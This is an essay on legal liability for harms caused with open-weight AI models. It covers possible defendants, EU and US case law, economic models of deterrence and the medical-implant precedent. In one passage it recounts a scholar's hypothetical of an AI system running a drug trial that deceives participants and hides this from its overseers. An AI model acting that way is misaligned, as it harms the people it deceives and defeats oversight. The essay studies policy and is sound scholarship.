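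When the Commission withdrew the AI Liability Directive, the Institute's proposal no longer had a law to amend. Deleting Article 2(2) of the Product Liability Directive would not achieve the same result, because that directive would still cover only products supplied commercially. Legislators would also have to change the definition of placing a product on the market, at least for AI models. The Commission's first formal evaluation of the Product Liability Directive is due by 9 December 2030.

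## Whom a victim can still sue, and who can pay

Someone injured through a misused open-weight model could try to sue the person who misused it, the maker of a derivative model, the website that hosted it, an integrator, or the releaser. The misuser is usually the easiest to blame and the least able to pay. The others may have more money, but each can argue that someone else caused the harm. No court appears to have decided whether a releaser is liable for a violent crime or cyberattack that a stranger carried out with its model. The best guides are recent cases about chatbots that companies run on their own servers, and some older ones about guns and factory machines.

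### The person who misused the model

The law is simplest when the victim sues the person who caused the harm. Someone who deliberately injures people or wrecks a hospital's computers is liable almost everywhere, whether or not they used a free AI model. The victim has to prove who did it, that they acted deliberately or carelessly, and how much harm they caused.

Claims usually fail because nobody can identify the attacker. Without usage records from the releaser, the victim depends on other traces, such as payments, messages or a laptop the police have seized. AI Law Wiki's *News-AI-ModelForge-Instagram-Lawsuit-2026* describes a suit by three women in Arizona who allege that a group of men took photographs from the women's Instagram accounts, used AI to turn them into pornography, and sold lessons in making AI "influencers" for $24.95 a month. The women sued three men by name and another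 50 as unnamed defendants. American courts let claimants sue unnamed defendants and then demand records from websites and internet providers, but the records may lead only to a stolen account or a country that won't cooperate.

Even when the victim knows who the attacker is, there is rarely enough money to pay for a death or serious injury. Liability insurance normally excludes harm that the policyholder caused on purpose, and people in prison earn very little. This is one reason victims of violent crime look for a company to sue.

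### The maker of a derivative model

The attacker may have downloaded a model whose safeguards someone else had already removed. That person may be easier to blame than the original releaser, because they removed the safeguards on purpose. If they advertised the modified model for hacking, they could hardly claim that hacking was unforeseeable.

The victim would have to prove that the attacker used this particular derivative, that publishing it was careless, and that the attack would not have happened without it. The last is especially hard to prove because Hugging Face hosts thousands of similar models.

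Strict liability is unlikely to help victims. In the European Union, it doesn't apply to hobbyists who alter a model, just as it doesn't apply to noncommercial releasers. In the United States, a bill called the AI LEAD Act would make those who deploy an AI system liable if they substantially modify it or intentionally misuse it, according to UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product*. But many of the people who publish altered models are individuals using pseudonyms, and the bill would not help a victim collect from someone who can't pay. A company that fine-tunes a model and sells the result is a much better defendant.

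### The host

Hugging Face is easy to find and more likely to be able to pay. A victim could argue that the company was negligent if it kept offering a model that it knew, or should have known, was meant for attacks.

In the United States the main obstacle is Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, which stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. In *Patterson v Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025), the New York Appellate Division, Fourth Department, relied on it to reject claims over a 2022 mass shooting at a Buffalo supermarket. Survivors and victims' families had argued that social media companies radicalised the gunman by recommending racist content to him. According to the law professor Goldman, the judges split 3–2, and the majority held that the First Amendment also defeated the claims (*Social Media Services Aren't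 Liable for Buffalo Mass-Shooting*). The families took the case to New York's highest court, where the Knight Institute, a free-speech organisation, filed a brief in July 2026 (Knight Institute, *Patterson v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, 2026).

If Section 230 protects a company even when its software recommends harmful posts, a site that only stores files for download seems to have a stronger claim to immunity. But it isn't clear that a model's weights are "information" in the same sense as a post. Section 230 also might not protect a host that runs the model for its visitors, because the host might be partly responsible for producing the output.

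Hugging Face is a defendant in one case about open-weight models. EVOX Productions (2026) sued it for copyright infringement in a federal court in California, along with Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, and others. Section 230 gives no immunity from intellectual property claims, so the outcome will be a poor guide to claims for injury.

A victim who got past Section 230 might accuse the host of helping the attacker. *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida, suggests that this would be hard to prove. A mother sued the chatbot company Character Technologies and Google after her 14-year-old son killed himself. The judge explained that aiding someone else's wrong requires actual knowledge of it and substantial assistance, and that routine services do not count as substantial assistance. The claim against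 Google survived because Google had allegedly known that the chatbot was dangerous and supplied computing services tailored to the company's needs. Hugging Face, by contrast, offers much the same storage to everyone. A victim would have the strongest case if somebody had warned the host about a specific model and the host had left it up.

Under the EU's Digital Services Act, too, a host is generally not liable for illegal material it doesn't know about, provided it acts promptly once it finds out.

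### The integrator or deployer

An integrator is often the best defendant. The EU directive makes it strictly liable even if the defect came from a free model. American law is less settled. The judge in *Garcia* accepted that the chatbot app was a product for claims about its design, such as its failure to check users' ages, but not for claims about the ideas expressed in the conversations. The same reasoning could apply to an app built on an open-weight model.

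A business that uses a model in its own operations (a deployer) could be liable for negligence. Suppose a company gives an open-weight AI agent internet access and leaves it unsupervised, and the agent breaks into another company's systems. The law professor Paul Ohm told a Senate subcommittee that hacking laws might not apply in such cases, because nobody intended the break-in, but that state tort law is flexible enough to deal with them (Roll Call, *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents*, 2026). Some bills would go further and make deployers answer for developers whom the victim cannot sue.

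Many deliberate attacks involve no integrator, because the attacker runs the model directly. Integrators also vary widely in their ability to pay. A medical device maker probably has insurance, while the developer of an app for making fake nude pictures may have no assets and no known address.

If the integrator cannot pay, the victim might sue the releaser as the supplier of a defective component. *Garcia* gives releasers some support against such a claim. The judge said that Google had not supplied a component if Character Technologies had merely used technology similar to what Google had made public. Google remained a defendant because the mother alleged that it had also contributed intellectual property and taken a substantial part in building the product. A releaser that publishes its weights and never hears from the integrator will argue that it only made technology public.

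The comparison is imperfect. The judge relied on an earlier case in which makers of generic drugs copied the wording of another company's label. An app that runs on Llama contains the model weights that Meta produced, so Llama looks much more like a component than a label does. A releaser that helps a business install and adapt the model would be closer to Google's alleged position.

### The releaser

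When the releaser is a company such as Meta or Alibaba, it may be the only defendant with enough money to compensate victims of a serious attack. If strict liability is unavailable, the victim must prove negligence, perhaps by showing that the releaser published the weights despite alarming test results.

The most relevant lawsuit so far concerns Stable Diffusion, Stability AI's image model. Three teenagers in Tennessee allege that someone made sexual images of them with a phone app that relied on Stability AI's tools (Michigan Public, 2026). They were already suing xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, and added Stability AI as a defendant in the summer of 2026. Their lawyers at Lieff Cabraser allege that Stability AI trained its open-weight models on child sexual abuse material and released them without adequate safeguards, which let other people build "nudify" apps on them. The court does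 not appear to have ruled on these claims.

If the allegations are true, at least two people, the app's developer and its user, made their own choices between the release and the injury. A releaser in this position will argue that it had no duty to control strangers, that a criminal's decision broke the chain of causation, and that someone altered the model after release. The strength of all three arguments depends on what the releaser could have foreseen.

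### No duty to control strangers

People generally have no legal duty to stop strangers from hurting each other. A shop that sells a kitchen knife does not have to ask how the customer plans to use it. But someone who creates a danger may have a duty to be careful about it.

Florida has a broad version of this exception. Anyone whose activity creates a general and foreseeable risk to others has a duty to reduce that risk if they are in a position to control it. The judge in *Garcia* found that the mother had alleged enough to meet this test by claiming that the defendants knew the chatbot was dangerous and released it to the public anyway. The judge was not persuaded, however, that the company's control over its chatbot gave it the sort of duty that a hospital has towards a patient in its custody.

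A releaser of weights may know just as much about its model's dangers. It will argue that it could not control them, because developers lose control of a model once they publish it (Khawam 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). The victim can reply that the releaser had control when it decided to publish. *Garcia* does not settle this dispute, because Character Technologies could still change or shut down its chatbot after launch.

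Other states are less generous to victims. In *Hamilton v. Beretta* (2001), relatives of people shot with illegally obtained handguns argued that gun makers had marketed and distributed their products carelessly. New York's highest court held that the makers owed them no duty of care. It was reluctant to hold companies liable for criminals they could not control, especially when several other people had handled the gun between the factory and the shooting. A releaser's lawyers could make a similar argument about a model that several strangers had passed along.

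Many of the new chatbot cases depend on what a company knew about a particular user. *OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits* (Dupré, 2026) reports 30 new suits over the school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The law firm Edelson (2026), which represents some of the families, alleges that OpenAI knew about the shooting eight months in advance and chose not to tell the police. In a case over a shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

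These cases all involve ChatGPT, whose conversations pass through OpenAI's servers. A releaser never sees what people type into a downloaded model. The releaser could therefore make OpenAI's argument more convincingly, and a victim could hardly make the argument in the Tumbler Ridge cases. The victim would have to rely on what the releaser knew, or should have known, about the model in general before publishing it.

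### A criminal act that breaks the causal chain

The releaser will also argue that the attacker freely chose to commit a crime and is solely responsible. Courts often accept this argument. Under the second *Restatement of Torts*, however, a crime does not relieve a careless defendant of liability if the likelihood of such a crime is part of what made the defendant careless. If a hotel leaves its master keys on the front desk and a thief uses them, the hotel cannot escape liability by blaming the thief, because the risk of theft is the reason for locking up the keys.

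How much this exception helps depends on how specifically the releaser had to foresee the crime. Every large developer knows that some criminals will use its model for something, and a court is unlikely to find that enough. It would be different if the developer's own tests had shown that the model could take over a hospital's network, and the developer knew how easily people could remove its safeguards. An attack on a hospital would then be the kind of risk that made the release careless.

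Victims may find plenty of evidence that AI companies foresaw the risks. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Behind the Curtain*, argue that no other industry has documented its own foreseeable risks as loudly as AI, and that claimants' lawyers will use the warnings in court. They expect companies' lawyers to press for less candour as a result. They also say the defence is likely to reply that warning about dangers and working to reduce them is evidence of care.

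Publishing less about a model's risks would not necessarily protect its releaser. Negligence depends on what a reasonably careful developer would have foreseen, so a company that avoided testing its model could not use its ignorance as a defense. A releaser that tested its model thoroughly and acted on the results would probably be in a stronger position than one that ran no tests, even though its reports would give the victim more to quote.

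No recent ruling decides how this applies to AI. The case with the closest facts concerns Suzanne Adams, whose son killed her and then himself after months of conversations with ChatGPT. Axios' *OpenAI, Microsoft, Sam Altman sued for wrongful death in murder-suicide case* (2025) reports that, according to the complaint, hers was the first case against an AI company to allege harm to a third party. The son's estate sued separately in federal court, and its claims include strict liability for defective design and failure to warn, according to Courthouse News.

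In April 2026 a judge refused to pause the federal case, finding only that the state proceedings might not resolve all the claims, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). The ruling left open whether the company owed anyone a duty and whether the chatbot caused either death. In *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots*, Ayanian (2026) expects the negligence claims in such cases to depend on causation. In California, the test is whether the defendant's conduct was a substantial factor in causing the harm.

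*Garcia* doesn't resolve the question either. It concerned a suicide, and at that early stage the judge had to assume that the mother's allegations were true. Calvert (2026) reported in *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues* that the parties were likely to settle, which would leave no appeal ruling for later courts to follow.

Causation would often be harder to prove against a releaser than against the company behind a hosted chatbot. OpenAI's system exchanged messages with Adams's son for months, while a releaser may have done nothing after publishing a file. But a cyberattack might be easier to connect to a model than a murder would be in one respect, because if investigators can show that the model wrote the program that shut down the hospital, the court would not have to speculate about how a conversation affected someone's state of mind.

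### Alteration after release

If the attacker or someone else has retrained the model, the releaser can say that it never published the dangerous version. American product liability law traditionally applies only if the product reaches the user without substantial change.

New York strictly limits a manufacturer's liability when someone else modifies its product. In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), a worker injured his hand through a hole his factory had cut in the safety gate of a moulding machine. The state's highest court held that the manufacturer was not liable for a defective design, even if it could have foreseen the change, because the factory had disabled a key safety feature. Training a model to stop refusing dangerous requests looks very similar to disabling a safety feature.

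The same court later softened the rule in *Liriano v. Hobart* (1998), which involved a meat grinder without its guard. It held that a manufacturer may still have a duty to warn about the danger of removing a safety device. That duty might help someone who uses an altered medical model in good faith, but it would do little for the victims of an attacker who wanted the safeguards gone. Courts in many other states ask whether the manufacturer could have foreseen the alteration. That test would help victims much more, because every major developer knows that people remove safeguards from open-weight models.

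A victim may do better to argue that the model was already defective when the releaser published it. CyberScoop reports that the plaintiffs in the Stable Diffusion case accuse Stability AI of releasing version 1.0 despite knowing that its training data included child sexual abuse material. On this view, the app developers exploited an ability that Stability AI's training had produced. The same argument could apply to a language model that learned how to make a weapon from documents its developer could have filtered out. It would not work if the dangerous ability came entirely from later training by someone else.

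### Developers in other countries

Since most of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, many victims would have to sue a foreign developer. They would first need a court with authority over that developer, which can be difficult even within one country. In *Garcia*, the two founders of Character Technologies disputed the Florida court's authority over them personally, and the judge gave the mother 90 days to gather evidence on the point. A Chinese laboratory that posted a model for anyone in the world to download could argue that it had not directed its activities at Florida in particular. That argument would be weaker if the laboratory also sold access to the model there.

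Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, gives an example in which a company in Southeast Asia builds a medical chatbot on an American open-weight model such as Llama, and the chatbot gives false health information. The local company's liability is fairly clear, but the foreign developer's is unsettled. Tran adds that countries differ in how they measure compensation and in how well their courts work, so two people with the same injury might recover very different amounts.

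The victim must also deliver the court papers and obtain evidence. China does not allow foreign claimants to serve a lawsuit there by post, so the papers have to go through its government, which can take many months. Chinese law also forbids companies from giving data stored in China to a foreign court without official approval. A European court could respond by presuming a defect under the directive, which might win the case for the victim but would not make the company pay.

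To collect the money, the victim needs a court where the developer has assets. China has a treaty with France on enforcing each other's civil judgments but none with the United States, so an American would have to persuade a Chinese court that the two countries' courts treat each other's judgments reciprocally. It is usually easier to seize assets in the victim's own country, such as a bank account or payments that customers there owe the developer. A developer that sells access to its models abroad will have more of these assets than one that only gives its weights away.

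European victims can instead sue the importer, or a representative the manufacturer has appointed in the EU. This works well for physical goods, but when someone downloads weights directly from a website, there may be no importer, and the developer may never have appointed a representative.

A victim who sues in the right country may still find that the releaser is a subsidiary with hardly any assets. Courts generally do not make owners pay a company's debts. Under the test the judge described in *Garcia*, a claimant must show that the owners dominated the company, used it fraudulently or for an improper purpose, and caused the injury by doing so. Setting up a company to limit one's losses is not improper in itself, although it may reduce the incentive to be careful.

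### An invented attack

In this invented example, an attacker downloads a free model, removes its safeguards and uses it to shut down the computers of a hospital in the European Union. The losses come to 100 million euros: 30 million for deaths, 20 million for injuries and 50 million for the hospital itself. The attacker has 0.2 million euros. The nonprofit that released the model has 3 million euros and no insurance.

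The open-source exemption applies, and the victims cannot prove that the nonprofit was negligent, so they recover only the attacker's 200,000 euros. If they share it in proportion to their losses, a family that lost 1 million euros gets 2,000 euros.

If the law made noncommercial releasers strictly liable, and the victims could show that a defect in the model caused the harm, the nonprofit would pay everything it had, raising the total to at most 3.2 million euros. Under the directive's rules, the nonprofit's money would go to people and not to the hospital, so the family would get about 62,000 euros instead of 2,000. That is still only about 6% of the family's loss, before legal costs. The exemption therefore costs the victims at most 3 million euros out of 100 million. If they could prove negligence, they could claim the nonprofit's money despite the exemption.

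If the releaser were a solvent company that supplied the model commercially, the exemption would not apply, and the company, if held strictly liable, could pay the full 50 million for deaths and injuries. The directive does not cover the hospital's own loss. The hospital could try to prove negligence under national law, but it might not recover all of its loss, since countries such as Germany restrict negligence claims for purely financial loss.

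| Releaser's position | Most that victims recover (million euros) | Least left unpaid (million euros) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Exempt nonprofit, no negligence proved | 0.2 | 99.8 |
| Nonprofit held strictly liable | 3.2 | 96.8 |
| Solvent company held strictly liable under the directive | 50.2 | 49.8 |
| Same company, but no court can enforce the judgment | 0.2 | 99.8 |
| Same company, but the victims cannot prove a defect or causation | 0.2 | 99.8 |

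These figures assume that a liable releaser owes the full loss the law covers, even though the attacker is also liable. In some American states, a negligent defendant may owe only its own share of some or all of the damages, and a jury might assign most of the blame to the attacker. A rich releaser that lost the case might then owe only a small part of the loss.

Removing an exemption helps victims only if a court can make the releaser pay, the releaser has enough money or insurance, and it is legally responsible for causing the harm.

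## Deterrence and the cost to innovation

A releaser that expects to pay for harm has a reason to test its model more thoroughly or withhold the weights. An open-source exemption from liability weakens that reason. Its defenders accept this because they think the threat of lawsuits would stop people from sharing useful models. Whether they are right depends on how dangerous the model is and how much the releaser has to lose. Even strict liability can fail to stop a poor organisation from releasing a dangerous model, though it can 
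stop a rich company from releasing a useful one. Research on medical devices shows that liability can drive suppliers out of a market, but other studies have found only temporary effects, or more innovation where liability was higher.

### Taking care, and deciding whether to act

Economists usually study these questions with a model that Steven Shavell helped to develop. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell 2005) considers someone who can spend an amount x on precautions. The more they spend, the lower the probability p(x) of an accident that causes harm h. Society does best when the total cost, x + p(x)h, is as small as possible. By this standard, a developer should spend $1 million on tests that reduce the expected harm by $3 million, but not another $1 million that would reduce it by only $200,000.

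In principle, both main liability rules lead the developer to take the right amount of care. Under strict liability, the developer pays for the precautions and for any harm, so its costs are the same as society's. Under negligence, it pays for harm only if it took less care than the courts require. As long as the courts require the right amount, taking that much care is the developer's cheapest option. Negligence is harder for courts to apply, though, because they have to work out what the right amount was. They may also miss precautions that leave no trace, such as how attentively staff read the test results.

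Negligence and strict liability have different effects on whether a company acts at all. A demolition company that takes every reasonable precaution will still occasionally crack a neighbour's wall. Under negligence it doesn't have to pay for the wall, so it will accept some jobs that do more damage than they are worth. Under strict liability it has to pay, so it will turn those jobs down. According to Shavell, courts may leave this decision out of negligence because it is so hard to judge. A court can tell whether a company handled explosives carefully, but not how many buildings it should have demolished.

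The distinction between an activity and the care taken in doing it is less clear for open-weight models. Releasing a model's weights could count as an activity, like demolition. But a developer can often offer the same model through its own servers, so a court might also regard releasing the weights as a careless way to supply it. Negligence claims would then discourage some dangerous releases, and the European exemption, which leaves those claims in place, would weaken deterrence less than it first appears to.

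### When a release is worth the risk

Shavell's basic model counts the benefit to the person who acts but not to other people. This omission matters a great deal for an AI model that its developer gives away. In *A Positive Theory of Strict Liability*, Hylton (2008) explains the choice between strict liability and negligence partly by how far an activity's benefits, as well as its risks, fall on others.

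For a single release, let b be the releaser's gain and e the benefit to everyone else. Let p be the probability that the release causes a catastrophe that would not otherwise have happened, D the damage, and A the releaser's assets. The release is worthwhile for society if b + e exceeds pD. A strictly liable releaser compares b with p times the smaller of D and A, because it cannot pay more than it has.

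In this invented example, the releaser gains $20 million, other people gain $80 million, and a catastrophe would cause $10 billion in damage. The table, in millions of dollars, compares a releaser that could pay for all the damage with one that has $200 million.

| Chance of catastrophe | Worthwhile for society? | Releaser able to pay in full | Releaser with 200 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | Yes (100 against 50) | Refuses (20 against 50) | Releases (20 against 1) |
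| 1.5% | No (100 against 150) | Refuses (20 against 150) | Releases (20 against 3) |

Society would want the model released as long as the chance of catastrophe was below 1%. A releaser that could pay for all the harm would release it only if the chance was no more than 0.2%, while one with 200 million would accept a chance of up to 10%. Strict liability therefore makes the rich releaser too cautious and barely restrains the poor one.

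An exemption from strict liability has the opposite effect on the rich releaser. That releaser would now make the useful release at 0.5%, but also the harmful one at 1.5%, unless the prospect of a negligence claim stopped it. For rich releasers, the exemption therefore does good if the model is fairly safe but harm if it is dangerous. It would not change the poorer releaser's decision in either case, so it makes little difference to deterrence for poor releasers, just as it made little difference to compensation in the earlier example of a nonprofit and a hospital.

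The model also provides the best economic argument for treating free releases leniently. If the developer charged for access instead of publishing the weights, and captured 60 million of the 100 million in benefits, it would go ahead at a 0.5% risk even under strict liability, because its revenue would exceed its expected liability of 50 million. Strict liability would stop it from releasing the weights for free, although the total benefit and the risk are the same. In practice the difference may be smaller, because a company that releases weights for free often expects to gain customers or attract staff, and because a developer that hosts its AI system can reduce the risk.

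### Releasers with little to lose

*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the example of an electricity company with assets of 100 million dollars that is considering a nuclear plant. An accident could cause billions in losses, but the company can lose only what it has, so it may build a plant that it shouldn't. It may also spend too little on safety once the plant is running.

Shavell found that negligence encourages care better than strict liability does in this situation. In the release example, suppose that spending 2.5 million dollars on testing and data filtering would cut the chance of catastrophe from 1.5% to 0.5%. Society should want these precautions, since they would reduce the expected damage by 100 million. Under strict liability, the releaser with 200 million would not take them, because its expected payment would fall by only 2 million, from 3 million to 1 million.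 Under negligence, if the courts required the precautions, a releaser that took them would owe nothing. It would save the whole 3 million, which is more than the precautions cost.

This favours an exemption like the European one, which removes strict liability but keeps negligence, at least for releasers without much money. But the advantage depends on whether victims can prove carelessness. If the releaser expected victims to succeed only half the time, skipping the tests would cost it 1.5 million on average, and it would skip them. Evidence rules, such as those in the EU's abandoned AI Liability Directive, therefore affect deterrence as well as compensation.

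A releaser with few assets also has little reason to buy insurance. Someone with $30,000 who insures against a $100,000 judgment spends 70 percent of the premium on losses they would not have had to pay. A law could require insurance, but Shavell (2005) warns in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance as Solution to the Judgment-Proof* that this may keep people with few assets out of an activity.

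### Weil's case for strict liability and punitive damages

In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), the legal scholar Gabriel Weil observes that developers of advanced AI impose risks on strangers without bearing the cost. Weil proposes making them bear it through strict liability and a new use of punitive damages, so that they take account of disasters they could never pay for.

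Weil argues in *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk* that negligence will often be extremely difficult to prove, and that under current American law, declining to build or deploy a system does not count as a reasonable precaution. Courts could avoid the problem by applying the existing doctrine of strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities, which covers uncommon activities that create a serious risk of physical harm even if everyone is careful. In the magazine Noema, Weil compares developing the most advanced AI to keeping wild animals or blasting with dynamite. Legislators could also impose strict liability directly.

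Weil also thinks strict liability would encourage safety research. A company sued for negligence can defend itself by showing that it followed established practice. A strictly liable company pays whenever its system causes harm, so it saves money by finding new precautions.

Strict liability alone can't deter harm that exceeds a company's assets. Once a disaster is large enough to bankrupt the company, one ten times larger costs it nothing more. Weil proposes charging companies for the risk of a disaster when a smaller accident suggests that one could have happened. In one of Weil's examples, an AI system running a drug trial deceives people into taking part and hides this from its overseers. A hundred participants each suffer 100,000 dollars of harm, 10 million in all. The jury also finds that deploying the system created a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing 1 trillion dollars. The expected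 cost is 2 billion dollars, so each participant would receive another 20 million in punitive damages.

This would be a large change in American law. Courts normally award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, and they are reluctant to award a large multiple of the victim's actual loss. Here the multiple would be 200. Weil also knows of no precedent for basing an award on a disaster that didn't happen, and thinks legislation is more likely than a court ruling to bring about the change (Weil, 2024, *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*). The participants would receive far more than they had lost, although Weil considers sending part of the money to an AI safety fund.

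The threat of an award also deters a company only to the extent that the company expects a smaller accident, or near miss, to happen first. After a near miss, a court might order the releaser with 200 million dollars and a 1.5% chance of catastrophe to pay punitive damages of 150 million, the expected damage from the catastrophe. If the chance of a near miss is 50%, the releaser expects to pay about 75 million and will not release the weights. If the chance is 10%, it expects to pay 15 million, plus at most 3 million for the catastrophe itself. The total is less than its 20 million gain, so it will still release them.

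Weil accepts that the scheme would work badly if near misses were rare. Companies might also learn to prevent the small accidents that lead to lawsuits without doing much about the large ones. To limit this, Weil would allow punitive damages only to the extent that the cheapest way of preventing the small accident would also have reduced the risk of catastrophe.

Both problems seem worse for open-weight models. If a downloaded model behaves dangerously on someone's laptop, the user may tell nobody, and a criminal whose attack fails is even less likely to report it. A nonprofit with $3 million also could not pay a $150 million award, even if the jury had calculated it correctly.

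### Objections to the proposal

Weil was replying to *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, by van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024). By Weil's account, they think tort law should mostly fill gaps until proper regulation arrives, and they worry that strict liability might hinder innovation. Weil answers that strict liability would discourage innovation only when the risks exceed the expected benefits. That is true if the developer receives all the benefits. In the release example, the developer receives only a fifth of them, so strict liability stops a release that is worth twice its expected damage.

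Weil argues that governments should pay for benefits to other people directly, through grants, tax credits or prizes, instead of letting developers impose risks on strangers. With a grant of 80 million dollars, a rich releaser would make the right choice for society in both examples. Its total gain of 100 million dollars would exceed the expected damages of 50 million at a 0.5% risk, so it would release the model, but not the 150 million at a 1.5% risk, so it would refuse. But the grant would give a releaser with few assets one more reason to go ahead with a dangerous release. Someone would also have to estimate the benefit to others in advance, and volunteers who post small models are unlikely to apply for grants.

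The other main objection is that some harms are too large for any defendant to pay for. *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) lists four considerations in choosing between liability and safety regulation: who knows more about the risk, whether those responsible could pay, whether they would be sued, and what each system costs to run. Developers know their models better than officials do, which favours liability. But the damages from a catastrophe caused with an open-weight model might well exceed the releaser's assets, and victims might never trace the harm to the releaser. Both problems favour regulation before release.

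Ketan Ramakrishnan defends negligence, with qualifications, as the main basis for liability when developers build and release general-purpose models. But *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) concludes that liability is an inadequate way to govern the most advanced AI, and in some respects makes matters worse. Society relies heavily on developers to discover the risks, so Ramakrishnan wants government bodies or independent experts to have the power to investigate these risks as well.

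Weil doubts that regulators could do better, since they too would have to estimate the risk of catastrophe, and do so before any system had failed. But Weil makes an exception for open releases, where direct regulation may be justified because liability would not cover some of the harm. If terrorists built a biological weapon with a modified version of a model that Meta had released, Meta could plausibly be liable. If the release instead helped Chinese laboratories catch up, and this pushed OpenAI into rushing out a harmful system, no court would hold Meta responsible.

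### What happened to medical implants

The strongest evidence that liability can suppress innovation comes from medical implants. *When does product liability risk chill innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2019) studies what followed the 1990 bankruptcy of Vitek, the leading American maker of jaw implants. Many of its implants had broken up inside patients. Since Vitek could not pay, patients sued DuPont, the large chemical company that had supplied a polymer for the implants.

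Each implant contained about five cents' worth of DuPont's material. DuPont had earned only a few thousand dollars from the business, but it faced 651 lawsuits involving 1,605 patients and their spouses. It won every case that went to trial, but the litigation took ten years and cost more than 40 million dollars. Meanwhile, silicone suppliers faced lawsuits over breast implants.

Other suppliers wanted to avoid DuPont's experience. DuPont itself stopped selling materials for permanent implants, and Dow Chemical and Dow Corning did the same in 1992. In an industry survey, about 60% of suppliers were unwilling to supply implant makers, and they gave fear of lawsuits as the main reason.

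Galasso and Luo compared patents for implants with patents for other medical devices from 1985 to 1995. They left out jaw and breast implants to see what happened to products that had not caused the scandal. After 1990, patenting of the remaining implants fell by 36% relative to other devices. It fell more among American companies than among foreign ones, which found it easier to buy materials abroad. Hospital data showed no significant fall in demand for implants. The loss of suppliers was therefore probably an important cause. The suppliers' own patenting of polymers did not fall, so the harm fell on the companies that lost their materials.

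In 1998 Congress passed the Biomaterials Access Assurance Act, which exempts suppliers of raw materials from liability if they take no part in designing, testing or making the implant and the material is not dangerous or defective. Patenting recovered over the next four or five years. Galasso and Luo don't claim that the Act caused the recovery, because implant makers had also looked for new suppliers and offered to cover suppliers' legal risks. They estimate that the missing devices cost at least $4.1 billion a year, but the estimate does not fully account for the harm patients avoided because fewer products failed.

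### Studies with milder results

Other research gives less reason to worry that liability reduces innovation. Galasso and Luo describe a 1993 study by Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore, who found that large American firms that spent more on liability insurance also spent more on research. In a separate study, Galasso and Luo found that patenting of medical devices fell after states reduced doctors' exposure to malpractice claims. One explanation is that the threat of lawsuits increases demand for safer products.

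Galasso and Luo (2024), in *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, studied how lawsuits affected 45 leading medical device companies from 1995 to 2020. Sixteen of the companies faced a total of 37 large groups of lawsuits in that period. While a group of lawsuits was under way, usually for about seven years, the defendants introduced about 40% fewer new products of the kind at issue. The rate recovered soon afterwards. The defendants did not introduce fewer products of other kinds or apply for fewer patents, and the devices they launched after the lawsuits had fewer and less severe safety problems.

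The Foundation for American Innovation's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* (2025) claims more broadly that innovative technologies very often face limited liability. Its examples include COVID vaccines, SpaceX launches, mobile phone towers and social media. But a list of successes doesn't show that liability would have prevented them, and this one leaves out medical devices, which are innovative and attract many lawsuits. Legislators have also sometimes given victims something in return for limiting liability. The American law that limits drug companies' liability for childhood vaccines also created a no-fault compensation scheme.

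### How far a releaser resembles DuPont

Galasso and Luo expect the implant result to apply when a large company supplies a general-purpose input to many small businesses that may go bankrupt, and the harms are hard to predict or insure against. They mention AI as a possible case. Open-weight models fit this description well. Meta may earn nothing from a start-up that builds a medical app on Llama, but it is the obvious company to sue if the app kills someone and the start-up goes bankrupt.

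Meta might have even more reason to withdraw than DuPont did. DuPont could refuse to supply implant makers and keep selling to everyone else, but a developer that freely releases a model's weights can't choose who downloads them. A licence that forbids medical use might help the developer in court, but it would not stop anyone from using the model that way. So a developer worried about one dangerous use may have to withhold the model from everybody.

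On the other hand, a withdrawal would probably do less damage in AI than it did to implant makers, who lost materials that they could not easily replace. If Meta stopped releasing new models, start-ups could keep using the weights they already had, or pay for access to a model on someone else's servers.

The reasons for protecting suppliers also apply only in part. Congress protected them because the company that designs an implant can judge better than the supplier whether a material suits it. The developer of a medical app built on Llama could likewise be the better judge of whether the model suits the app. That reasoning does not apply to a model that can write software for breaking into computers, because such a model is dangerous without any further product design. The 1998 Act also left patients with a manufacturer to sue, while someone attacked with a downloaded model may have only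 the attacker to sue. The implant example is therefore a good reason to protect a releaser when an integrator built the faulty product, but a much weaker one when a criminal ran the model directly.

### Volunteers

DuPont's experience also helps explain why volunteers might fear lawsuits they would probably win. A programmer might value the satisfaction and reputation from releasing a small model at 2,000 dollars. If getting a groundless claim dismissed would cost 50,000 dollars, a 4% chance of facing one would cancel out that benefit. A much smaller chance of losing their home might deter a cautious person.

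There seems to be no good evidence on how many volunteers have withheld a model for this reason. The case for protecting them is still fairly strong. Victims of a serious accident would lose little from that protection, at most a claim to the programmer's 300,000 dollars, whereas without it the public might lose a useful model.

The European exemption only partly protects volunteers, since they would still need a lawyer to fight a negligence claim. The American law on implant materials gives suppliers more protection because it lets them ask the court to dismiss a case early. In the law's first 18 years, suppliers relied on it in five cases and won them all.

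### The 2026 open letter and its critics

Most of the recent argument about openness has concerned bans, not liability. In July 2026 the Trump administration was considering action against open-weight models, including sanctions on Chinese laboratories that it accused of copying American ones. The launch of Kimi K3 prompted American technology companies to publish a letter defending open weights, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Fortune's *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open weight AI models after Kimi* (2026) names Nvidia and Microsoft as the letter's leaders, while Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026) gives Microsoft the main role.

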